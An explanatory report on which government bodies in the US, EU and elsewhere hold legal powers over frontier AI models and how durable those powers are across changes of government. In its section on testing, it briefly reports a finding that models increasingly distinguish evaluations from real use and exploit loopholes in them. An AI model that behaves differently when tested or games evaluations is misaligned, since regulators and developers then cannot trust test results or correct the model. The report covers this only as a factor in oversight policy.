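# Which Public Bodies Hold Authority over Advanced AI, and Whether It Survives a Change of Government

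## What authority over an AI system consists of, and what counts as its lasting

Public authority over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the legal power of governments and their agencies to order something done about an AI system. Officials can use this power to have a system tested, stop its release, limit who uses it, fine the company that built it, or decide how the state itself uses it. Many of these powers are only a few years old, and some rest on instruments that a single successor could revoke within hours. This report therefore covers both who holds these powers today and whether they survive a change of government. It focuses on the United States, because most of the leading developers work there and its arrangements have changed most since 2023. It also covers the European Union, Britain, China, South Korea, Japan and Canada for comparison.

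### What a public body can take hold of

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which a computer adjusts during training to improve the model's outputs. Whoever holds the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It distinguishes the model from the system, which is the finished product with its chat window, filters and web access. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time.

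There is no agreed definition of frontier AI. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on capability and on computing power, along with the view that the term is hype. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Updating the definition as the field advances is sensible, but it makes it hard for lawyers to tell whether a law currently covers a given model. Legislators and officials have mostly used the amount of computation in training instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives two such thresholds, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and mentions a bill that used a training cost of $100 million.

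A legal threshold set as a fixed number of computing operations is easy to write down but goes out of date, because frontier training runs have doubled in size about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Officials also rely on figures that companies report about themselves. Developers can also reach frontier performance with models below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) relays four ways of doing so: further training of a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model, and spending more computing power when the model answers. A body with severe powers over the models its law covers may therefore have none over a model just under the threshold.

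A public body can act at successive stages of a model's life, starting with the chips and data centres. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Hardware in that quantity is hard to hide and has few suppliers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists export controls, production quotas, licences and identity checks on customers among the available tools. The next stage is training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes linking controls on chips and training, so that only companies that accept oversight could get the newest chips and start a potentially risky training run.

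Authority over an AI system can also include the right to test it before release. Bengio and colleagues report that such tests have become less reliable because models more often distinguish them from real use and exploit loopholes in them. A right to test therefore yields less knowledge than it once did. A developer can also use a model internally before anyone outside the company sees it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal duties apply mainly from external release, so few of them cover this earlier period.

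A developer can release a model with closed or open weights. If the weights are closed, the developer keeps these numbers to itself and customers use the model through a website or programming interface, so an order to the developer can still cut off access later. If the weights are open, anyone may download them, and no order to the developer can recall the copies. After release, a public body can regulate who gets access and how the state's own offices use the model, and it can respond to harm through investigations, penalties and lawsuits.

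### Seven powers

Talk of "regulating AI" tends to run together seven different things that a public body might be able to do.

1. Demand information. The developer must hand over documents, its own test results or reports of accidents.
2. Test. Officials, or examiners they appoint, run their own trials on the model. A right to read the developer's results does not include this.
3. Set standards, that is, describe how developers ought to build, secure or evaluate a model. Many standards are advice.
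4. Block or withdraw. The body can forbid a release or an export, or order a product off the market.
5. Restrict users. The model stays available, but only to some people: vetted companies, say, or citizens of certain countries.
6. Fine the developer, or whoever else broke a rule.
7. Direct use. A minister or commander decides which AI systems public employees work with and for what. This power comes from command over staff and budgets, and needs no authority over the developer.

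Any of the first five powers may be binding, meaning that failure to comply carries a penalty, or may amount only to a request.

A public body that holds one power over AI does not automatically hold the others. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a regulator with three powers: to compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene after harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute argued that even with excellent technical skill, a gap remains when companies cooperate only by choice and no regulator acts on the results. The power to restrict who may use a system is also separate. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that legal thresholds and company safety policies specify what developers must do as models improve, but hardly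 address who may obtain the resulting capability.

Conversely, an export office may be able to stop a shipment without employing anyone who could evaluate a model, and a procurement office may remove a product from every ministry while private firms go on using it. When someone says that an agency "oversees" frontier models, this often means only that it holds one or two of the seven powers.

### Who can undo each instrument

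Every power rests on a legal or political instrument, and some instruments require more people's agreement to remove than others. The order below is conventional, from firmest to weakest, and follows American rules where countries differ.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Congress and the states together | Two-thirds of both houses, then three-quarters of the states |
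| Treaty | In practice usually the president alone | Notice to the other countries, often with a waiting period |
| Statute | Congress with the president, or over a veto | A new statute |
| Regulation | The agency that issued it, or Congress | Public notice, comments and reasons that hold up in court; or a new law |
| Executive order | The president alone | A signature |
| Agency letter or guidance | The agency, at the president's direction | Usually another letter |
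| Contract | Either party, within its terms | Notice of termination, or waiting for it to expire |
| Voluntary pledge | The company that made it | An announcement, or quiet neglect |

The treaty is out of place on this ladder, at least in the United States, where one person may be able to end a treaty more easily than a statute. A president needs the Senate's consent to make a treaty, but the Constitution has no provision for leaving one, and over the twentieth century presidents came to do so on their own. *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, the research office of the US Congress, traces that history. In 2023 Congress passed the first statute forbidding a president to withdraw unilaterally from a particular treaty, the North Atlantic Treaty. The Justice Department had already argued in 2020 that Congress may not interfere with such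 decisions, and no court has settled the point. Repealing a statute, by contrast, requires a new act that passes both houses and is presented to the president.

Regulations are in the middle of the range of durability, and they last mainly because repealing them is slow. An agency that wants to repeal a final rule must in most cases publish the proposal, take comments, generally for 30 days or more, and be ready to defend its reasons before a judge. The Congressional Research Service's *With the Stroke of a Pen* (2016) notes that courts have typically rejected attempts to skip the notice and comments. A new president can, however, freeze rules that are not yet final. The Congressional Review Act also provides a fast procedure for cancelling recent rules. Under it, both houses and the president can void a rule from the last months of the previous administration, and the agency may not then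 issue one that is substantially the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes both of these shortcuts.

An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. No statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021), but lawyers accept that power as part of the office. A valid order has the force of law, but the next president can revoke it without anyone else's approval. The Congressional Research Service therefore expects policies that rest on orders to last less well than those made by other means (*Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, 2024). A president also cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not granted. Agencies can withdraw their letters and guidance just as easily, since most of them never went through public comment.

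Contracts and pledges are also weak because the company, as well as the state, can withdraw from them. Pledges matter more than one might suppose, because most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary as of February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues found that only a few jurisdictions were starting to make them legal duties.

The ladder ranks instruments only by how hard they are to remove, so an instrument's place on it doesn't show how much legal force the instrument has. A letter can stop a company within a day if a statute or regulation gives letters that effect, and a statute may contain only advice. The gaps between the ladder's levels also vary by country. A prime minister with a loyal majority in parliament can often repeal a statute about as easily as an American president can get a regulation rewritten. In the European Union, "regulation" can mean a law passed by the EU's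 legislature, which belongs with statutes on this ladder.

### When a government changes, and what has to survive

A change of government means a new head of government or a change in which party controls the legislature. This covers four situations: a new leader from the same party, a new leader from a rival party, a new party controlling the legislature under the same leader, and a rival party taking both the leadership and the legislature at once. A new minister or agency head alone does not count, though such appointments can have large effects.

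The four put different instruments at risk. A new president can revoke orders and letters on the first day, whoever controls Congress. A hostile Congress under the same president can withhold money but will struggle to repeal anything over his veto. A party that wins both can change statutes and use the fast procedure to overturn recent rules. Party matters at least in a president's first days. The Congressional Research Service lists every recent president who took over from the other party, from Reagan to Biden, as having frozen pending rules in that period. An arrangement's survival is also weak evidence of its durability when the successor liked it anyway, and stronger evidence when the successor was a rival.

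What has to survive is less obvious than it sounds. Four tests serve here, and the scheme is this reference's own.

Authority over an AI system can last in four respects. Legal power lasts if the instrument is still in force and still permits what it permitted before. The organisation lasts if the body still exists with staff and a budget, even under another name. Its purpose lasts if it still works on the problem its founders set it up to address. Actual use lasts if someone still exercises the power.

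An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a country founds an Office for Model Examination with sixty staff and one task, testing whether new frontier models could help people make biological weapons. An election brings in another party. The new minister keeps the office, its director and all sixty posts, and raises the budget by a tenth, but she tells the staff to spend their time certifying that domestic AI products work as their sellers claim, so that they sell better abroad. Three years later, the office has run no weapons tests since her order. It has survived as an organisation, with more money than before the election, but has completely stopped serving its original purpose. The founding statute still stands, so a later minister could restart the tests immediately.

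Similarly, an agency may have a legal power it cannot use. Congress can forbid the agency to spend money on enforcing a particular rule, normally for one budget year. The rule remains in effect, as the Congressional Research Service points out, but companies don't know how much it matters in practice.

Purpose is the hardest of the four to judge, because founders often state several aims and officials can describe almost any new task as a continuation of the old one. The founding text is the best available standard. Purpose can also change between elections. Mahoney and Thelen argue in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* that slow, piecemeal changes can matter greatly in their own right, and a shift that began two years before an election should not be attributed to the winner. Actual use is also hard to judge. If no releases have been blocked, officials may have abandoned the power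 to block them, or every company may be complying to avoid its use.

### Kinds of evidence

Legal texts show who may order what and who can take that power away, but not whether anyone has tried. Cases in which officials used a power show this, along with how quickly the power works and how the company responds. There are few such cases in AI, and the dramatic ones are more likely to become public than the routine ones.

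Comparing policy before and after a change of government addresses the question most directly, but the technology also changes between the two periods. A new government may drop a testing rule because it dislikes testing, because the models have outgrown the rule, or for both reasons. Theories of how governments bind their successors help distinguish motives from means and suggest which arrangements should last, but they don't show that the proposed mechanisms work in practice. Statistical studies cover enough orders, agencies and laws to estimate survival rates, which a handful of AI cases cannot do. However, most of the bodies and laws they count have nothing to do with AI, so applying their averages to a testing office founded in 2023 requires assuming that it resembles the others.

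## United States federal law: who may order what

No federal statute gives an American agency general authority over frontier models. Presidents and departments rely on older laws that Congress wrote to deal with factories, radio stations, foreign enemies and dishonest sellers. The fullest survey of these laws is the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum that ranks eleven groups of powers by how much they could contribute to tracking and licensing AI. The institute wrote it while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was still in force, so some details are out of date.

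### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could steer industry for national defence. Congress let four of the Act's seven original titles expire in 1953, including those that granted powers to requisition property and to fix prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

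Under Title I, the president can require a company to accept a federal contract and fill it ahead of other work, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. An official could use the contract power to get chips or cloud computing for the government before other customers. In theory, the Commerce Department could turn the allocation power into a licensing scheme by allotting scarce chips only to developers that meet its safety requirements. The Institute for Law & AI, which outlines this scheme, doubts that anyone will try it, because recent administrations have been reluctant to use the full breadth of Title I. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used Title I mostly to get more masks and ventilators made.

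Title III covers subsidies, loans and purchase commitments, to which the government can attach conditions. Title VII has mattered most for AI so far. Its section 705 lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Commerce Department had mainly used the section for one-off surveys of particular industries, and its last survey of the AI sector was in 1994. Biden's 2023 order relied on it to make developers of the largest models report continuously on their training runs, security and safety test results. The institute finds the public arguments against that use legally weak but concedes that open-ended reporting in peacetime was unusual. Section 705 also covers inspection of a company's records and property, but it is unclear whether a government test of a model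 would count as an inspection.

The Act expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again in October and November 2025. A law of November 2025 extended it to 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025)), and the annual defence bill then extended it to 30 September (Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026)). A stopgap funding law moved the date to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record (2026)). At the beginning of December there was no sign of a further extension, though a pending bill, H.R. 7688, would add five years.

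Four provisions of the Act have no expiry date. One lets the president approve voluntary agreements within an industry, which gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The institute suggests that AI developers could use such an agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities or to set a pace for the growth of training runs. Another permanent provision is the legal basis for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of departments that reviews foreign purchases of American companies and can recommend that the president block them. If the rest of the Act lapsed, the president could still approve an agreement among AI developers but could no longer use the Act to compel any of them to report.

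A new president can revoke an order based on the Act. Congress can also end most of the Act's powers by letting them expire, which the president cannot veto.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, authorises the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to write and enforce the Export Administration Regulations. The bureau keeps a list of more than 3,000 items, which can include software and data, that companies may not export, or may not export to certain countries, without a licence. The regulations also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States, as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Large AI developers employ and serve many foreigners, so a licence requirement on a model would affect their business at home as well as abroad.

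The bureau also lists foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. It restricts exports that the seller knows will contribute to missiles or to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and it forbids Americans to support such weapons work through contracts, services or employment. Wilful violators face up to twenty years in prison.

The bureau's quickest instrument is the "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular activity. On 26 August 2022 the bureau sent one to the chip designer Nvidia about sales of certain chips to China and Russia, and the requirement took effect immediately. When Nvidia later redesigned its chips to stay below the limits in a general rule, the bureau rewrote the rule to cover the new versions. Until recently the bureau used these powers mainly on hardware, but in June 2026 an export-control order took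 two AI models offline.

The main gap is published software, which the regulations generally stop covering once a developer makes it available to the public without restriction. The institute concludes that the bureau generally cannot use the regulations to restrict free and open-source software. A developer that releases open weights may therefore avoid a control that would apply to a competitor with a closed model.

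Most federal regulations last partly because repealing them is slow. Export rules have less of this protection, because the 2018 Act exempts the bureau from the usual notice-and-comment requirements and from the general statute on judicial review of agencies. A successor can withdraw a letter with another letter, rewrite a rule quickly, or leave the rule alone and grant every licence. The statute would stay in force in all three cases, so a later president could restore the controls just as quickly.

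### Two emergency statutes

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The institute cites a count in which the Act was the sole or main basis for 65 of 71 emergencies declared under the general emergencies statute of 1976. A president could use it to require American AI developers to pass safety evaluations before selling access to foreign customers, or to set security conditions for foreign models sold in the United States.

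Congress excluded personal communications and "informational materials" from the Act, so that sanctions would not stop books, films and news from crossing borders. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on these exclusions when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok. It is unclear whether model weights count as informational materials. A developer could argue that they are data like any other, and the government could answer that nobody reads them and that they work more like a machine part.

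An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and he can end it sooner. In practice, emergencies continue under later presidents. In his 2023 order, Biden told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, relying on an emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in April 2015. By then the presidency had twice passed from one party to the other. Commerce proposed the customer rule in January 2024.

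Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is a much less likely source of authority over AI. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the president may close or take over radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Read literally, this might cover most computers and data centres. The institute thinks a president is unlikely to use the section for AI, since doing so would have no precedent and courts might well reject the literal reading. If a president closed a data centre this way, a successor could reopen it by ending the emergency.

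### Consumer protection, public money and testing by agreement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. The commission can act before anyone is hurt, and it can pursue a company that gives others the means to deceive. Most of its lawsuits over poor data security ended in settlements under which companies adopted specified security practices and accepted outside audits. In several cases, companies had to delete models built on illegally collected data. The institute suggests that the FTC could treat the careless release of a frontier model in the same way.

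That would be case-by-case oversight by an agency that knows more about fraud than about weapons. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, so the serious penalties come when the company breaks a settlement or order. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act separately lets the commission demand confidential business information for a study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The FTC opened an inquiry into leading AI developers in 2026. A later majority of commissioners can drop an inquiry, settle a case cheaply or reopen an old order.

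The president can also influence AI developers through federal purchasing. Under the Procurement Act, he sets policy for federal contracts, and courts have generally accepted conditions with a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient buying. An order could require AI suppliers to accept independent testing, or to avoid subcontractors that refuse it. His power over grants is weaker, because the Constitution gives spending decisions to Congress. A developer can avoid the terms by declining the money, and companies with large private revenues can afford to. A successor can change the policy with a new order, though signed contracts keep their terms until someone amends or ends them.

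CAISSI, the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and CAISI until autumn 2026. It has no binding power of its own and tests models when developers agree. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept this voluntary approach. It directs agencies to create a framework in which a developer may let the government use a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

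CAISSI also appears to have no founding statute. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that Congress had passed it. Without such a law, a commerce secretary could rename the centre, reassign its staff or close it, subject to any conditions Congress puts on the department's funding.

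| Law | Who holds the power | What it can compel | Main limits | How a successor can undo its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | President, through several departments | Priority for federal orders; allocation of goods; information | Expires 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it; little precedent for restricting production | Revoke the order, or let the Act lapse |
| Export Control Reform Act | Commerce Department | A licence before export, including release to foreigners at home | Published software mostly exempt; free-speech challenges | New letter, new rule or generous licensing |
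| IEEPA | President, after declaring an emergency | An end to foreign transactions, or conditions on them | Needs a foreign threat; informational materials exempt | End the emergency or revoke the order |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | President, after proclaiming war or emergency | Closure or takeover of certain devices | Application to AI untested | End the emergency |
| FTC Act | Federal Trade Commission | Information; changes in practice through cases and settlements | Proceeds case by case; few fines for first violations | Drop cases, reopen orders, replace commissioners |
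| Procurement Act and grant conditions | President for contracts; mainly Congress for grants | Safety terms for those who take federal money | Developers can decline the money | New order or new contract clause |
| No founding statute found (CAISSI) | Commerce Department | Nothing; developers consent to tests | No penalties | Reorganise or close the centre |

### What Congress holds

Congress can create, change or remove every power in the table except those the Constitution gives the president, but he can veto its bills. Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026 and take over the committees on 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Ending debate on most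 bills takes 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will therefore need Republican votes in the Senate to pass nearly any AI statute, and then either Trump's signature or many more Republican votes to override his veto.

Funding gives Congress a stronger position, because the government needs new funding laws every year and Congress can put conditions in them. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed new rules for federal grants that would expand political review of awards. The stopgap law that extended the Defense Production Act barred the office from finalising those rules before 11 December. A similar ban could stop an administration from adding or removing AI conditions on grants, but it would expire with the funding law, so Congress would have to pass it again each time.

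The president has also contested how far this power goes. A few days before the budget year ended in September 2026, Trump asked Congress to cancel $810 million in approved spending, so late that the money could expire before Congress voted. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the president may not withhold money until it expires. The administration disagrees. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court let a similar $4.9 billion manoeuvre go ahead in 2025 without ruling on its legality. Until the Court settles the matter, Congress can fund an AI testing office but perhaps cannot guarantee that the office will get to spend the money.

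Congressional committees can subpoena documents and testimony without the president's agreement. The new majorities can use this power sooner than any other, and incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, chip sales and the industry's ties to the White House. A subpoena can obtain a developer's internal test results, but it cannot keep a model off the market. It is not yet clear which committees will issue the subpoenas. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, and some incoming chairs have since lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

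The Senate confirms commissioners, cabinet secretaries and many of their deputies. From January a Democratic majority can reject Trump's nominees to the FTC or the Commerce Department, but it cannot choose replacements. It will get less help from the fast procedure for cancelling recent regulations, which also needs the president's signature, because presidents rarely cancel their own administration's rules.

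### What courts hold

Judges can suspend an order, strike down a rule, or decide that a statute did not give an official the power they claimed. They cannot begin a case themselves, so an unlawful demand stands if the company chooses to comply rather than sue. Three doctrines have the most influence on how a court would rule on a federal order about AI.

Until the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear regulatory statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find an agency's view persuasive, and Congress can still expressly leave a matter to the agency's discretion. This makes it harder for an agency to claim authority over frontier models under an old statute. For example, if the FTC claimed that releasing a poorly tested model is an unfair practice, it would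 have to persuade a court that this is the better reading of the law.

The decision also limits later administrations. Previously, a new administration could replace one reasonable reading of an unclear statute with another. Now a court's reading stands until Congress or another court decision changes it. If an agency wins a case about its AI powers, later officials may decline to use those powers but will struggle to argue that they don't exist. If the agency loses, later officials will struggle to claim them.

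Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power-plant emissions. A national licensing scheme built on the Defense Production Act or section 606(c) would probably face the same objection. The Court has also read emergency law narrowly, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026) that the president's power under IEEPA to regulate imports does not include tariffs. An administration claims less power when it sends a letter to one company about one product, which may be one reason to govern this way.

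Free-speech law limits orders that restrict a model's release. Courts have held that source code can be protected expression, and in the 1990s they struck down export rules against publishing encryption software as prior restraints (bans imposed before anyone speaks). The Institute for Law & AI thinks model weights may have weaker protection than source code, because they tell a computer what to do and humans cannot read them. That distinction seems sensible, but courts may not accept it. The government has a stronger case for restricting a closed model, because an order to stop selling access to private software resembles ordinary trade regulation, whereas a ban on posting weights online looks much more like the encryption cases.

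### Trump v. Slaughter and the FTC

The FTC's independence used to rest partly on removal protection, a rule that officials may be dismissed only for stated causes. The FTC Act let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that restriction in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935, and Congress designed many later agencies assuming the ruling would stand.

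In 2025 Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any of the listed causes. Both sued. Bedoya then resigned, and a district court ruled that Slaughter was entitled to return to her duties. The appeals court left that ruling in force, but the Supreme Court suspended it and took the case (Mayer Brown, 2026). On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor* and holding the FTC's removal protection unconstitutional.

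The ruling covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that not every office Congress creates necessarily has such power. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Roberts also wrote the ruling in a separate case about the Federal Reserve, which the president lost.

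A new president can now change FTC policy sooner after an election, though the agency keeps its statute, its staff and its powers over business. Commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and a new president used to have to wait for vacancies before his party had a majority, even though he could name the chair at once. He can now dismiss every commissioner he disagrees with on his first day. The Senate must still confirm replacements, so a president facing a hostile Senate could empty seats faster than he could fill them. Overall, a new president can more easily stop FTC cases against AI developers and can start them somewhat more easily.

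The decision also limits how Congress could design a future AI regulator. Congress could still give commissioners long terms and require members from both parties, but if the commission issues licences or fines, the president could probably remove them at will. Members of a body that only tests models and publishes results might have a better claim to protection from removal, because the body arguably exercises no executive power, but the Court has not considered such a case.

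### Whether existing powers are enough

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that relying on existing agency powers is the most effective way to govern AI in most sectors, at least in the near term. It reasons that federal agencies already regulate almost every sector in which companies will use AI, so officials can respond quickly and draw on specialists they already employ. CSET tested this argument on commercial aviation and found that the Federal Aviation Administration's powers generally cover AI in aircraft systems and air traffic control, although the agency would have to update its rules on software, testing, pilot licensing and cybersecurity. It also found shortages of expertise and reliable tests that would affect other agencies too.

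The Institute for Law & AI asked whether the government could track and license frontier models and their hardware without new legislation, and answered, in short, that it could not. This conflicts less than it seems to with CSET's conclusion, which comes from a study of aviation. An aircraft already needs a certificate before anyone flies it, so the aviation agency can refuse one that contains an unsafe AI system. A frontier model needs no certificate. The same model may also write software and answer medical questions, and each sector's regulator sees only the uses in its own field. CSET's study is good evidence about AI inside regulated products, but it is weak evidence about the release of a general-purpose model.

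Under existing law, the government can demand information about frontier models as long as the Defense Production Act remains in force or the FTC opens a study. Officials can also limit foreigners' access, decide what federal offices buy, and publish standards, though these are mostly advisory. Violating export rules or an FTC order can lead to fines, but no federal law makes releasing a dangerous model to Americans an offence in itself. Officials have no clear legal basis for requiring testing before release or blocking a purely domestic release. The June 2026 export order is evidence against the institute's pessimism, since it shows that officials can use an old statute to take a model offline. But officials who can stop a model under export law still have no clear right to examine it first, and may have to rely on what the developer chooses to disclose.

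The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November 2026 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat, New Jersey) and Mike Lawler (Republican, New York), would add a requirement that developers give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release and before deploying substantial modifications. The agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence and code-breaking, would have 30 days, extendable by 30, to look for capabilities that could assist serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

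That last provision keeps a slow agency from blocking a model indefinitely. It also lets a future administration easily neutralise the law by understaffing the review office and letting the deadlines pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for compulsory safety rules for frontier developers, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

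## Written law outside the United States

The European Union already has the kind of statute that Congress is still debating. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the legal category that includes frontier models. Britain, China, South Korea and Japan have written much less law specifically about models. In Britain and Japan, a minister who wanted to stop a model would have to use a law written for another purpose.

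### European Union: the duties and the enforcer

The AI Act calls model developers "providers" and sets two levels of duties for them. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model, but it doesn't need permission to release it.

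Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce these duties. It works through its AI Office, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes as having sole authority over the rules for general-purpose models. The Office is part of the Commission and has no legal independence. Under the Act, the Office evaluates models and talks to providers, while the Commission makes formal demands and imposes fines. The politicians who lead the Commission, whom the member states nominate, are therefore ultimately responsible for any fine.

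The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the Commission can act against new models a year before it can act against older ones still in use.

### European Union: from a request to a fine

The European Commission's first power is to demand information. Article 91 of the amended Act, as published on the Commission's website, lets it request the documents a provider had to draw up and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission has also recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel, which can ask it to obtain information for the panel's own work and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks.

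Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It may do so only if the provider's information was not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office is investigating systemic risks from a model in that class, for instance after an alert from the panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, though that phrase may be wide enough to cover them.

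American officials lack this right to test models. It allows investigations of particular models but doesn't set up a routine examination of every new one. It also applies late in a model's life, because the Act's duties apply mainly to models that a provider places on the EU market.

The Commission can then require changes. *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with the basic duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU
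- steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level"
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it

The third measure, withdrawal, is the most severe but has the loosest wording. Only the second measure requires an evaluation and a serious concern, while a withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still demand strong reasons, because EU law requires any such measure to be proportionate. A withdrawal would also apply only in the EU, so the same model could stay on sale in New York or Tokyo.

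Although the Act uses the word "request" throughout, the Commission's requests are binding power in the sense used here, because a provider that refuses risks a fine. A provider can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them legally binding by a formal decision, without new legislation.

The last step is a fine, which *Article 101* caps at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the cap is €15 million, which is half a year's turnover for a start-up with €30 million in sales. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

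The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine for refusing access for an evaluation, or for giving a misleading answer to a request, is the same as for breaking a safety duty, so providers have less reason to keep officials out. Before deciding, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The provider can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

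Article 101 appears to have a gap. Its rules for setting the amount of a penalty mention periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company disobeys, but the article does not set a maximum for these payments or say when the Commission can impose them. A very rich developer might prefer to pay a single fine and keep a model on sale, although the Commission could then open a second case.

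The Commission can legally go from a first question to a fine within one procedure. However, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" and says it reserves the formal powers for cases where the talks fall short.

### European Union: stronger powers over a developer's own products

The Act treats a model and the finished system built on it separately, and the AI Office has stronger powers to investigate some systems than the models inside them. Under Article 75, the Office alone supervises a system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the underlying model, as with a developer's own chatbot. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for several sensitive areas, such as critical infrastructure,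 the courts and AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, and for systems provided by police, border agencies or financial institutions.

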